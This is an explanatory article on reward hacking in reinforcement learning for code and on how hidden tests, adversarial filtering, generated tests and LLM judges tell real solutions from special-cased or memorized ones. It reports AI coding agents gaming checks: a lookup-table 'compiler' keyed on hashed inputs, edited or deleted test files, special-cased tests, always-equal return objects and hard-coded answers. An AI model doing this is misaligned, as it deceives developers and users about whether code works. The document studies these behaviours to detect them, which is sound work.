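# Hidden tests, adversarial filtering and mutation or property-based testing as ways to tell real solutions from special-cased or memorized ones

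## How can a program that does not solve the task earn the same reward as one that does?

Hidden tests, adversarial filtering, and mutation or property-based testing are ways of finding out whether an AI model that passed a programming task really solved it. Developers need these methods because they ordinarily run the model's program on only a few inputs and accept it if the outputs match the expected ones. A program can pass this check and still be wrong on many other inputs. It can also be right on every input because the model had the answer in its training data, in which case passing is weak evidence of how the model would do on a new problem.

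Many developers also use the result of this check to train models by reinforcement learning. A *policy* (the model or agent whose outputs the developer scores) attempts a task many times and receives a number, the reward, for each attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-reward attempts more likely. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) calls unit tests "a reliable and scalable learning signal". Unit tests do scale, but their reliability depends on whether programs that don't solve the task can also pass them. *Reward hacking* means earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

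### From passing tests to reward

The code that computes the reward can be very short. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version of about 25 lines that does not examine how the submitted program works. It writes the program and the tests into a temporary folder, runs the tests, and returns 1.0 if they all pass and 0.0 if any test fails or the run exceeds three seconds.

Full-scale training uses much the same rule. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents an Amazon training recipe in which the policy writes 64 programs for each coding problem. Each program runs against the same selection of at most 50 tests and earns a reward of 1 if it passes all of them and 0 otherwise.

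Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, set out the mathematics. A problem comes with K tests, and s_k is 1 if the program passes test k and 0 if it fails. The pass rate is then

r = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_K) / K.

The binary reward is 1 when the program passes every test (r = 1) and 0 otherwise. Some developers use the pass rate r as the reward instead, so a program that passes half the tests gets half the reward.

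What moves the policy is how an attempt compares with its neighbours. In a common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), attempt i gets an *advantage*

A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ,

where R_i is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. (In practice a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Suppose the policy writes eight programs and two pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Now suppose that one of the two passing programs is correct and the other is a fake. Both have +1.73, and training pushes the policy towards both equally hard.

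### Why finitely many tests cannot pin down one program

Changing a correct program's output on a single input that the test suite leaves out produces a wrong program that still passes every test. If the task allows infinitely many inputs, there are infinitely many such programs, an observation that *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) credits to Solomonoff's work of 1964. A tester is in the same position as someone trying to guess a program from examples of its behaviour. *Beyond Pass/Fail* (2025), a survey of the links between testing and learning, attributes that comparison to Cherniavsky and Smith.

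Testing every input or formally proving the program correct could rule out such a program, but neither helps much here. A tester can try every input if there are finitely many, an exception discussed in the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. But a finite number can still be too large to test. For example, there are 2^99 sets of coin values, about 6 × 10^29, that include 1 and go no higher than 100. A formal proof covers every input, and *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) presents a reward built on a program verifier, but somebody must first write a formal specification. Even then, the reward needs a separate audit to reject submissions that alter the specification or assume what they were supposed to prove.

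Real test suites are often far from exhaustive. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, counts an average of 3.1 tests per task in MBPP, a widely used set of short Python exercises. Zhang also cites an audit of two other public benchmarks, where the tests for 25 to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

### One task, five submissions

The task is to make change. Given a set of coin values that always includes 1, and an amount, return the smallest number of coins that adds up to the amount. The policy may use as many coins of each value as it likes. It has three *visible tests*, tests that it can read or run while it works:

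- coins 1, 5, 10, 25 and amount 30, expected output 2
- coins 1, 5, 10, 25 and amount 40, expected output 3
- coins 1, 2, 5 and amount 11, expected output 3

Somebody had to compute those expected outputs, usually by running a *reference solution*, a program that the tester trusts to be correct.

The first of the five programs is a dynamic-programming solution that the policy worked out itself. It finds f(a), the fewest coins that add up to a, by solving small amounts first and building on them. It starts with f(0) = 0, and for every larger amount, f(a) = 1 + the smallest f(a − c) over all coin values c no larger than a. With coins 1, 3 and 4, this gives f(1) to f(5) as 1, 2, 1, 1, 2. For 6, the program compares f(5) = 2, f(3) = 1 and f(2) = 2, takes the smallest, adds one, and returns 2.

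The second program has the same text, but the policy recalled it from training data and, we assume, could not have derived it. This is a *memorized solution*. The assumption is plausible because change-making is a textbook exercise.

The third program is a table of the three visible inputs with their expected outputs, and it returns 0 for anything else. Code that recognises particular test inputs and returns their answers without computing them is called *special-casing*. Such code can be long. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that submitted a 2,900-line lookup table as a compiler. The fourth program returns 3 whatever the input.

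The fifth uses the greedy rule, which repeatedly takes the largest coin that fits and subtracts it. With coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25, this always gives the fewest coins. *Canonical Coin Systems for Change-Making Problems* (Cai, 2008) calls such a set of coins *canonical*, and *Characterization of canonical systems with six types of coins* (2021) says the greedy rule is optimal for almost all real currencies. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, the rule fails on 6, because it uses three coins (4, 1 and 1) when two 3s would do. Cai cites a theorem of Kozen and Zaks that puts the smallest failure for these coins strictly between 5 and 7, so 6 is the first. The rule then fails on 10, 14, 18 and every fourth amount after that, for a total of 24 failures among the amounts from 1 to 100. A *heuristic solution* is code like this, which follows a real rule that is right on many inputs but wrong on some that the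 task allows.

| Submission | 30 from 1, 5, 10, 25 | 40 from 1, 5, 10, 25 | 11 from 1, 2, 5 | Binary reward | 6 from 1, 3, 4 (not in the suite) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming, worked out | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2, right |
| Dynamic programming, recalled | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2, right |
| Table of visible inputs | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0, wrong |
| Constant answer | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3, wrong |
| Greedy rule | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3, wrong |

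Four of the five programs earn full reward, and two of those four are wrong. The suite rejects only the program that always returns 3, and only because it tests the amount 30. Without that test, this program would earn full reward too. Even with the test, it earns two thirds under a pass-rate reward. Returning a constant also turns up in practice. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), a benchmark that gives coding agents easy opportunities to cheat, describes programs that solve small inputs by brute force and return 0 for large ones, because 0 is usually right.

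Gabor and colleagues count special-casing as reward hacking but are unsure whether heuristics count, because they may be an agent's honest best effort. On 145 problems, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, submitted heuristic solutions 20.7% of the time and special-cased the tests only 2.1% of the time. For OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, neither figure was above 0.7%. A test suite designed only to catch lookup tables would miss most of Claude Code's faulty solutions of these two kinds.

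### A correct program and a skilled policy

People often confuse whether a program is correct with whether the policy that wrote it has the skill. A program is correct if it returns the right output on every input the task allows. The policy has the skill if it could write a correct program for a task of this kind that it hasn't seen before.

A recalled solution can be a correct program even though the policy did not work it out. Its text can match a worked-out solution character for character, in which case no test input will distinguish the two programs. Telling them apart requires giving the policy a changed task. For example, the new task might ask for the fewest coins that make 12 from values 1, 3 and 4, with at most two coins of each value. A policy that can only recite will submit the usual program again, which still answers 3 (three 4s), but the right answer is now 4 (4, 4, 3 and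 1).

Someone who needs change-making code for a till can use a recalled program. But recalled programs make a benchmark score unreliable as a forecast of performance on new problems, so developers try to keep benchmark problems out of the training data. Chang and colleagues compared their coding problems with the 1,055 problems of LiveCodeBench v6, a benchmark of programming-contest tasks, by looking for long shared strings of characters. They found no overlap by their criteria, but warn that the comparison does not rule out reworded problems.

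Skill without correctness happens as well. A policy may understand the recurrence perfectly, mishandle the amount 0, and fail.

### What an accepted submission is worth

The *false acceptance rate* of a set of checks is the share of wrong submissions that it passes, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of correct submissions that it fails. Gabor and colleagues found false rejections in contest problems whose scorer accepts only one of several valid outputs, and among correct programs that ran too slowly. If the coin task asked for the coins themselves, a test that expected 4, 4, 1 for the amount 9 would reject the equally good answer 3, 3, 3. The expected output can also be wrong. The Qwen developers generate candidate tests with their own models and keep the ones with the most agreement in a majority vote. If most of the voters reasoned greedily, the vote could produce 3 coins for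 the amount 6, and the suite would then fail the correct program.

From these two rates one can work out how far to trust a pass. Let p be the share of submissions that are correct, a the share of correct submissions that the checks accept (1 minus the false rejection rate), and b the false acceptance rate. Accepted submissions come from two places: correct programs contribute a·p, and wrong ones contribute b·(1 − p). Bayes' rule gives the share of accepted submissions that are correct:

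P(correct | accepted) = a·p / (a·p + b·(1 − p)).

Suppose a task's checks accept 95% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones, and 40% of submissions are correct. Out of 1,000 submissions, the checks accept 380 of the 400 correct programs and 30 of the 600 wrong ones. So 380 of the 410 accepted programs are correct, or about 93%.

Suppose the same checks are used on a harder task, where only 2% of submissions are correct. Out of 1,000 submissions, 19 of the 20 correct programs pass, and so do 49 of the 980 wrong ones. Only 19 of the 68 accepted programs, about 28%, are correct, even though the checks are just as good as before.

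Hard tasks therefore need checks that accept fewer incorrect programs. If the checks accepted every correct program on the hard task, the share of accepted programs that are correct would rise only from 28% to 29%. To get that share back to 93% while still accepting 95% of correct programs, the false acceptance rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.15%, a factor of more than thirty.

The 5% can also mislead because it is an average over whatever wrong programs the policy happens to write. Some researchers study unreliable checks by flipping test results at random, but *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which takes this approach, cautions that such experiments do not model persistent blind spots. Zhang argues that real suites have these blind spots, so a suite that accepts a wrong program once will accept it every time, and running the tests again doesn't help. *Miscomputation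 in software* (2017), a dialogue on the philosophy of testing, includes the suggestion that a repeated test adds no evidence while a new one does. But a thousand new tests with coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25 would not expose the greedy rule, while a single test with coins of 1, 3 and 4 and amount 6 would.

So the problem is to find checks that the likely imitations fail. *Hidden tests* are tests of the same task that the policy cannot read or run while it works. Developers watch the *visible-hidden gap*, the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones, for signs of code that fits only the visible tests. *Adversarial filtering* removes tasks that a weak model or a known shortcut can already solve. Mutation testing checks the tests themselves by making *mutants*, copies of a program with a deliberate change, and seeing whether the tests fail on them. Property-based testing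 checks whether the code satisfies a stated property on many generated inputs. The property may be a *metamorphic relation*, a rule that links outputs on related inputs. For instance, an extra coin value can never raise the fewest-coins count.

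## Do hidden tests catch programs written to pass the visible ones?

Almost any hidden test will catch the coin-task program that looks up the visible inputs in a table, but a heuristic like the greedy rule can pass many hidden tests.

### How many hidden tests does it take?

Let e be the probability that a program fails a randomly drawn hidden test. If the tester draws n tests independently, the program passes each one with probability 1 − e, so

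P(passes all n) = (1 − e)^n.

If a wrong program has a 1% chance of failing each hidden test (e = 1%), it passes all the tests about 90% of the time when there are 10, 37% when there are 100 and 5% when there are 300. As a rule of thumb, it takes about 3/e tests to bring a wrong program's chance of passing down to 5%.

The error rate e depends on how the tester draws the tests as well as on the program. Suppose that the tester of the coin task picks each amount at random from 1 to 100:

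| Submission | Coins in the hidden tests | e | Passes 10 tests | Passes 300 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | always 1, 3, 4 | 24% | 6% | practically never |
| Greedy rule | 1, 3, 4 in one test out of 24, otherwise 1, 5, 10, 25 | 1% | 90% | 5% |
| Greedy rule | always 1, 5, 10, 25 | 0% | always | always |
| Table of visible inputs | always 1, 5, 10, 25 | 98% | practically never | practically never |

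The table of visible inputs gets two amounts right, 30 and 40, because it lists them. So hidden tests are very good at exposing lookup tables, but they expose a heuristic only if the tester thought of inputs that break it.

The formula does not take into account how the program was written. A genuine attempt at a solution with a bug that affects 1% of inputs is as likely to pass 10 hidden tests as a program written only to pass the visible tests that is wrong on 1% of inputs.

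The calculation assumes independent draws, and 300 tests that repeat a few kinds of input provide much less evidence than 300 independent ones. It also assumes that the policy has no access to the hidden tests, since otherwise it could special-case those too, and that it gets no feedback from them. For example, a program that is wrong on 30% of inputs has only a 2.8% chance of passing 10 hidden tests. But if a policy can submit 100 such programs with unrelated errors and learn which ones passed, it has a 94% chance of finding at least one that passes.

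### A random hold-out

Gabor and colleagues checked what hidden tests catch using EvilGenie, their benchmark of 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. An agent works for up to ten minutes in a folder with the problem statement, a solution template, the visible tests and a script that runs them, and it can read and change every file. The researchers withhold a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to 10, and don't tell the agent that these exist. They add the hidden tests in a separate file after the agent has finished, so a program that reads its answers from the visible test file finds none for the hidden inputs.

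Nine of the problems are ambiguous because the scorer rejects some valid answers or a test breaks the problem's own rules. The other 145 are easier to interpret. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Gabor and colleagues report for those 145, and cover only programs that passed every visible test. "Honest" means the reviewers found neither special-casing nor a heuristic.

| Agent | Honest, passed all hidden tests | Honest, failed a hidden test | Special-cased or heuristic, passed all hidden tests | Special-cased or heuristic, failed a hidden test |
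|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 61 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Codex | 112 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini CLI | 85 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

(The table leaves out six correct programs by Gemini CLI, because that agent also edited or deleted test files.)

The hidden tests caught five of the eight faulty programs. They also failed four of the 262 honest ones, three for running too slowly and one for missing an edge case. Each of these four failed just one hidden test. The tests worked as a check on correctness, since a program that runs out of time has not met the requirements, but they did poorly at detecting gaming because four of the nine programs they flagged were honest.

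The three faulty programs that passed every test were all heuristics written by Claude Code. Gabor and colleagues blame a poor distribution of test cases in the original benchmark. Holding out tests at random does not fix this, because the visible and hidden tests come from the same pool, so any input missing from the pool is missing from both.

When the hidden tests are a random sample of all the tests, the wrong programs that pass the visible tests are also mostly ones that the hidden tests are bad at catching. Of Claude Code's 30 heuristic solutions, 24 had already failed a visible test. Suppose a problem has 30 visible tests and 10 hidden ones. A program that is wrong on 10% of inputs has only a 4% chance of passing the visible tests. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs has a 74% chance of passing them and, if it does, a 90% chance of passing the hidden tests too.

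The exception is code that recognises the visible inputs, because its score on the visible tests doesn't predict how it does on other inputs. No program that special-cased the tests passed all the hidden tests of an unambiguous problem. Two of the three Claude Code programs that special-cased tests on these problems also failed visible tests, because the agent had special-cased only a few of them. Gabor and colleagues conclude that a study of how often agents try to cheat must also include programs that failed.

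### Reading the code instead

Gabor and colleagues had more success with LLM judges, which are language models that read the problem statement and the submitted program, then label the program as reward hacking, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed with the human verdict every time. GPT-5 caught every hack that the reviewers knew of but wrongly flagged one honest program that had an adjustable parameter. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, missed four hacks. They found that hidden tests added very little to a good judge. When they later tested more models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, they dropped the hidden tests and used GPT-5 as the only judge.

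I would not lean hard on that ranking.

The researchers counted 12 hacks among the 308 submissions from Claude Code and Codex, only four of them on unambiguous problems. A judge that detects 70% of hacks would still find all four about a quarter of the time. The reviewers looked mainly at programs that some method had flagged, so a hack that every method missed would not count against the judges.

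LLM judges do worse on larger code. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) ran judges on attempts that they knew to be cheating. The judges detected 86 to 89% on contest problems, but only 42 to 65% on tasks that involve changing several files of a real software project. Even on short programs, a judge and a human can disagree. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared the labels of a small judge, GPT-5 nano, with human labels. Raw agreement ranged from 75 to 96% on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and from 88 to 97% on a set of LeetCode problems.

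Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that hidden tests are usually cheaper than a judge, and that a comment addressed to whoever reads the code can't change their results. A developer could run the tests first to reduce the number of calls to the judge, but this would let through heuristics like Claude Code's three.

### Hidden tests that combine features

SpecBench, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, has visible tests that each cover one feature and hidden tests that combine those features. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel, with one of about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent receives a specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests. There are an average of 93 hidden tests per task. For an SQL database, the visible tests check separately that the program can join tables, group rows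 and filter groups, and a hidden test does all three in a single query. The specification requires such combinations to work, and each reference solution passes both suites, so a perfect score is possible.

The agents run inside a search program that repeatedly has them write a new version of the code and compares versions using the visible tests. In one run on the C compiler task, Codex wrote a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the run, it wrote the 2,900-line lookup table mentioned earlier. Codex had run the visible test programs through GCC, a compiler already installed on the machine, and stored the results. Its "compiler" computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of its input source code, looks up the stored output and writes a program that prints it. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.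 The search program selected it over the real compiler because its visible score was higher.

The SQL case is less blatant. The agent wrote separate code for each feature, and each piece worked by itself, so the program passed every visible test. But the pieces did not share information about tables and columns. When a query joined employees to departments and then grouped by a column from the joined table, the grouping code could not find the column. The program passed 35% of the hidden tests.

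Gaps like these were common. With Claude Code, visible scores exceeded hidden scores by an average of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three search methods that Zhao and colleagues tried. Strong and weak models both scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, and only the hidden scores separated them. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew.

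The gap also grew with the size of the task. Zhao and colleagues found that its 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points (their abstract gives 28) for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. They suggest that larger programs have many more connections between parts than they have tests of single features. Ten features form 45 pairs, and 20 form 190. Length is a rough guide, however, because it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21) and the trend describes the worst runs rather than typical ones.

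If hidden scores lag visible ones because agents never see tests of combinations, showing them some should narrow the gap. Zhao and colleagues tried this while keeping the hidden suite fixed. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely moved on several others. They interpret this to mean that extra tests help an agent that could have built the combination but had no reason to, and don't help when the combination is too hard for it. The SQL result rests on only 11 hidden tests, each worth nine points. A gap can also shrink because the visible score fell, which is more likely when the visible tests are harder.

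### Why the two benchmarks give such different results

On EvilGenie's unambiguous problems, only nine of the 270 programs in the table above failed a hidden test after passing the visible ones. On SpecBench, gaps of 40 points or more were routine. The results differ partly because EvilGenie counts programs that fail at least one hidden test, while SpecBench compares average pass rates. The tasks, agents and time allowed also differ, so the contrast can't be attributed entirely to the choice of hidden tests.

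That choice still matters a great deal, because e can vary widely for the same program. For the SQL program, e is about 0 on tests of single features and about 65% on tests that combine them. If Zhao and colleagues had held back a random selection of their single-feature tests, the program would probably have passed them all. A random hold-out mainly shows whether the code depends on the particular inputs the agent saw. Holding out combinations also shows whether the code handles kinds of input the agent did not see.

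Hidden inputs similar to the visible ones can still reveal a lot of overfitting when an agent optimises for long enough against a small visible set. An earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues append to SpecBench, used ten optimisation problems with a limited set of public instances and a full private suite. In 46.8% of the evaluations, the agent improved the public score without improving the private one. On a second benchmark, for speeding up GPU code, the gap between public and private success rates grew from 26.4 points after 10 search steps to 57.8 points after 100. Each step compares candidates by their public score, which favours code that happens to do well on the public tests.

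### Does the gap measure gaming?

When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits such as the lookup table were rare. Far more programs had features that did not work together or had missed edge cases. They say that the agent behind the SQL program, which had a 65-point gap between visible and hidden tests, was not deliberately hacking. These findings do not support their claim that a positive gap, which they call the "reward hacking gap", reflects an agent gaming the tests.

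SpecBench also includes a case in which gaming its tests was impossible. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program, under human supervision, using a separate suite of over 900 test programs. Nobody developed the compiler against SpecBench's visible tests, yet it passed 97.8% of them and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from 61 of the 299 hidden tests, which check that the compiler rejects invalid C, such as a function call with too many arguments. Neither the visible tests nor the development suite includes tests of this kind. On valid programs that combine features, the compiler passed over 97%. The gap might have been larger if 150 of the hidden tests had not come from the development suite.

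A C compiler should reject invalid programs, so the hidden tests revealed a real defect. But the visible tests hadn't covered this requirement at all, and any compiler built to pass them could have the same defect even if no one had cheated.

A small gap does not prove honesty either. Some of the automated attempts at the C compiler had a gap of 0 because the compiler did not work at all and failed both suites.

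Khalifa and colleagues write that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones "is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking". In their study of how training spreads cheating, they gave models up to three visible tests per problem. One HumanEval task asks for the largest divisor of n that is smaller than n. The two visible tests used 3 and 7, both prime, so the expected answer was 1 each time. A model submitted a program that always returns 1, with a comment saying that it overrode the implementation to make the test pass. In a LeetCode task, another model wrote a sensible general algorithm but left out the step that sets the smallest element to 1. Every visible list already contained a 1, so the tests did not expose the mistake. Both programs pass the visible tests but are wrong in general, and the only way to tell the cheat from the mistake is to read the code.

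They also divide the number of confirmed hacks by the number of programs that passed the visible tests, because otherwise a model that failed everything would have a perfect hack rate of 0%. Suppose two models each make 100 attempts. Model A passes the visible tests 80 times, with 8 hacks, and model B passes 10 times, with 5 hacks. Model A has the higher hack rate as a share of all attempts (8% against 5%), but model B's is much higher as a share of passes (50% against 10%).

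A program that fails a valid hidden test is wrong whatever the reason, so the reason matters little when deciding whether to accept it. But the gap between visible and hidden pass rates reflects honest bugs and missing cases in the visible tests as well as cheating, so anyone measuring how often a model cheats also needs to look at the code.

### Hidden tests beside a classifier

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 shows how far the results of hidden tests can diverge from those of a classifier. Anthropic chose difficult coding problems on which an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had tended to special-case the tests, and checked that each problem had a reasonable honest solution. It then ran hidden tests on each model's solutions and separately used a classifier to look for gaming.

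| Model | Flagged by the classifier | Flagged by hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 44% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 12% |

Sonnet 3.7 does worst by both methods, but from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 the classifier rate fell by a factor of eleven and the hidden-test rate only by about half. Anthropic does not say whether the percentages refer to all attempts or only to those that passed the visible tests. If the two columns share a denominator, then at least 21% of Sonnet 3.7's solutions passed the hidden tests even though the classifier flagged them as gaming, and at least 8% of Sonnet 4's solutions failed the hidden tests without being flagged.

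Unintentional bugs could explain the Sonnet 4 figure, while the Sonnet 3.7 figure could come from special cases added to programs that otherwise work. The system card gives an example from another evaluation, in which Claude Opus 4 had to write a function that computes integrals. One test wrongly expected 0.152621, when the true answer was about 0.8427. The model wrote a correct general method, then added a line that rescales the result for that test. The program would pass hidden tests that use other integrals, even though it contains a special case.

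The choice of problems also favours the newer models. Anthropic picked the problems because Sonnet 3.7 had gamed them, and problems chosen for the weaknesses of Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 might have given different results.

The order of the two rates was reversed in the later system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which used a second version of the task set. Gabor and colleagues quote its results for Sonnet 4, which failed the hidden tests 5% of the time and triggered the classifier 14% of the time. They too found the denominator unclear, and they use their own data to show how much it matters. Claude Code running Sonnet 4 passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one in about 4% of all its submissions, or about 9% of those that passed the visible tests.

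### Tests that an honest program cannot pass

Testers can avoid the dispute over honest bugs by using a test that no correct program can pass. In the coin task, a tester could change the expected output for the amount 30 from 2 to 4. A program that passes this test has almost certainly departed from the specification to do so.

Zhong and colleagues altered the tests for problems from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects. They either changed one expected output or added a test that contradicts an existing one, and told the agents to put the specification first and leave the tests alone. For SWE-bench, they discarded any altered task that the original solution or an empty change still passed. GPT-5 then passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed output, but only 2.9% of the corresponding LiveCodeBench tasks. Methods for passing included editing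 the tests, special-casing them, and returning an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with.

These rates depend heavily on the instructions. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, a strict prompt telling the agent to stop and report flawed tests cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench version, letting the agent hand a faulty task to a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%. Anthropic saw a similar effect on its own impossible tasks, where a bug in a test or a missing dependency made an honest solution impossible. An instruction not to special-case lowered the hacking rate from 51% to 19% for Opus 4 and from 51% to 7% for Sonnet 4, but left Sonnet 3.7 at about 80%.

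An agent's behavior on impossible tasks may not predict its behavior on tasks that are hard but possible. Gabor and colleagues add that many of the recorded cheats correct a wrong test, which breaks the instructions but is arguably what a user would want. Their nine ambiguous problems are a natural version of the same situation. Codex running GPT-5 special-cased the tests on four of them, and Claude Code running Sonnet 4 did so on three. They read the ImpossibleBench results as showing corresponding rates of about 0% and 5%. They suggest that models are more likely to hard-code an answer that is valid but arbitrary than one that is false, though nine problems are too few to settle this.

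When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, the pass rate on the altered SWE-bench tasks fell to nearly zero. According to a footnote in a review draft of *ImpossibleBench*, most of the remaining passes seemed to come from agents that had written more general code to accommodate unexpected tests, so even with hidden tests, a pass does not always indicate cheating. But hiding the tests also lowered the agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored those scores and prevented test editing, but agents could still special-case the tests they read.

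## How many wrong programs pass hidden tests, and how are stronger tests made?

Hiding a test stops a policy from copying the answer, but it doesn't make the test better at exposing wrong programs like the greedy rule. Researchers measure how often wrong programs pass by rechecking programs that a test suite has accepted more thoroughly than the suite did.

### AlphaCode's hand check

DeepMind's AlphaCode, a 2022 system that wrote programs for contest problems, could generate a million programs for a single problem. With that many attempts, some wrong programs will pass almost any test suite. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) examined accepted programs from CodeContests, their own dataset of contest problems, and from two public benchmarks, APPS and HumanEval. For each dataset, they picked 50 problems that one of their models appeared to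 have solved and read one accepted program per problem.

| Tests | Average tests per problem | Accepted programs that were wrong | Accepted programs that were wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not applicable |
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, with extra tests | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

The original CodeContests tests were the examples in the problem statements plus the hidden tests that Codeforces, a contest website, shows after a contest ends. The model could not see the hidden tests while solving a problem, but 62% of the programs that passed all the tests were still wrong.

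Li and colleagues use "false positive rate" to mean the share of accepted programs that are wrong. This can be far higher than the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong programs that are accepted, when correct programs are rare. For example, if only one in every 1,000 generated programs were correct, and the tests accepted all the correct ones and 0.16% of the wrong ones, about 62% of the accepted programs would be wrong.

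The AlphaCode team made its extra tests by randomly altering existing inputs. Its software added to or subtracted from integers, flipped bits, and swapped or changed characters in strings. It then ran 30 correct programs on each new input and kept the input only if all 30 gave the same output. It stopped at 200 new tests per problem or after 10 hours of processor time.

These tests account for only part of the fall from 62% to 4%, because the team also dropped evaluation problems that still had too few tests or whose tests all had the same expected output. If every expected output is YES, a program that always answers YES would pass. The 4% is two programs out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%.

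Slow programs were harder to filter out. Even with the extra tests, 42% of the accepted programs gave right answers but would have run out of time in a real contest. Codeforces cuts off tests longer than about 400 characters when it displays them, so the tests the team could copy were mostly small, and making small changes to them produced more small tests.

### EvalPlus

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, did something similar for HumanEval. Their tool, EvalPlus, shows ChatGPT a task's reference solution and some of its test inputs and asks for more difficult ones. It then repeatedly alters these inputs in ways that suit their type, for instance by adding 1 to an integer or repeating an item in a list. (Mutation testing, by contrast, alters the program.) EvalPlus discards inputs that break the task's written conditions, such as "n must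 be greater than 0", and runs the reference solution to get the expected outputs. This raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.

One HumanEval task asks for the sorted elements that two lists share, without repeats. ChatGPT's program found the common elements and sorted them, but then converted the result into a Python set, which does not keep its elements in order. The original tests had answers like [2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], and small numbers like these happen to come out of a set in increasing order, so the program passed. When both lists are [6, 8, 1], the program returns 8, 1, 6 in the standard version of Python instead of 1, 6, 8.

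With the new tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Liu and colleagues also report that two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, overtook ChatGPT, so weak tests can rank models in the wrong order as well as inflate their scores. However, HumanEval has only 164 tasks, so WizardCoder's lead is about two tasks and Phind's about six.

Most of the 764 tests were unnecessary, since a selection averaging 16 per task gave almost the same scores (78.0% for GPT-4). Liu and colleagues chose the selection so that, among other things, it still caught every wrong program by other models that the full set caught. They also found mistakes in more than 10% of HumanEval's reference solutions and rewrote those solutions, because a mistake there makes the expected output wrong.

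### Programs that write tests

Some wrong programs fail only on large inputs with a particular structure, which random changes to small inputs are unlikely to produce. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the input is a tree with a length on every edge, and the task is to add up the distances from all the nodes to the root. A slow program walks from each node to the root separately, which takes about n × d steps for n nodes at a typical depth of d.

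If a tree has 100,000 nodes and each new node attaches to a randomly chosen earlier one, the average node is about 11 steps from the root, and the slow program needs about 1.1 million steps. If the nodes form a single chain, the average depth is about 50,000 and the program needs 5 billion steps. A good program starts at the root and works outwards, adding one edge length at a time, so it needs about 100,000 steps for either tree. The slow program would pass any number of tests with random trees but time out on one long chain.

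A language model can't reliably type out a chain of 100,000 nodes, but it can easily write a short program that prints one. HardTestGen makes use of this. It asks GPT-4o for four kinds of input:

- The model writes 10 small inputs itself, imitating the examples in the problem statement.
- It writes a function that returns a random input within the allowed ranges, and HardTestGen runs the function 20 times.
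- If a problem has only a few possible answers, such as Yes and No, random inputs might nearly all have the same answer. For these problems the model instead writes one function for each answer, and each function runs 10 times.
- The model describes several flawed programs, works out situations in which they would fail or run out of time, and writes a function that produces inputs for each situation. Each of these also runs 10 times.

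For the coin task, the model might name the greedy rule as a flawed program and write a function that produces coin sets like 1, 3 and 4.

The model next writes a *validator*, a function that checks whether an input follows the problem's rules, and HardTestGen throws out inputs that fail. To get the expected outputs, HardTestGen runs up to eight human-written solutions on the remaining inputs, looks for two that agree on more than 90% of them, and keeps the outputs on which those two agree. About a quarter of the problems need more than a direct comparison of text, for example because the order of the output doesn't matter, so the model writes a function that decides whether two outputs are equivalent. All of this costs about $0.23 per problem.

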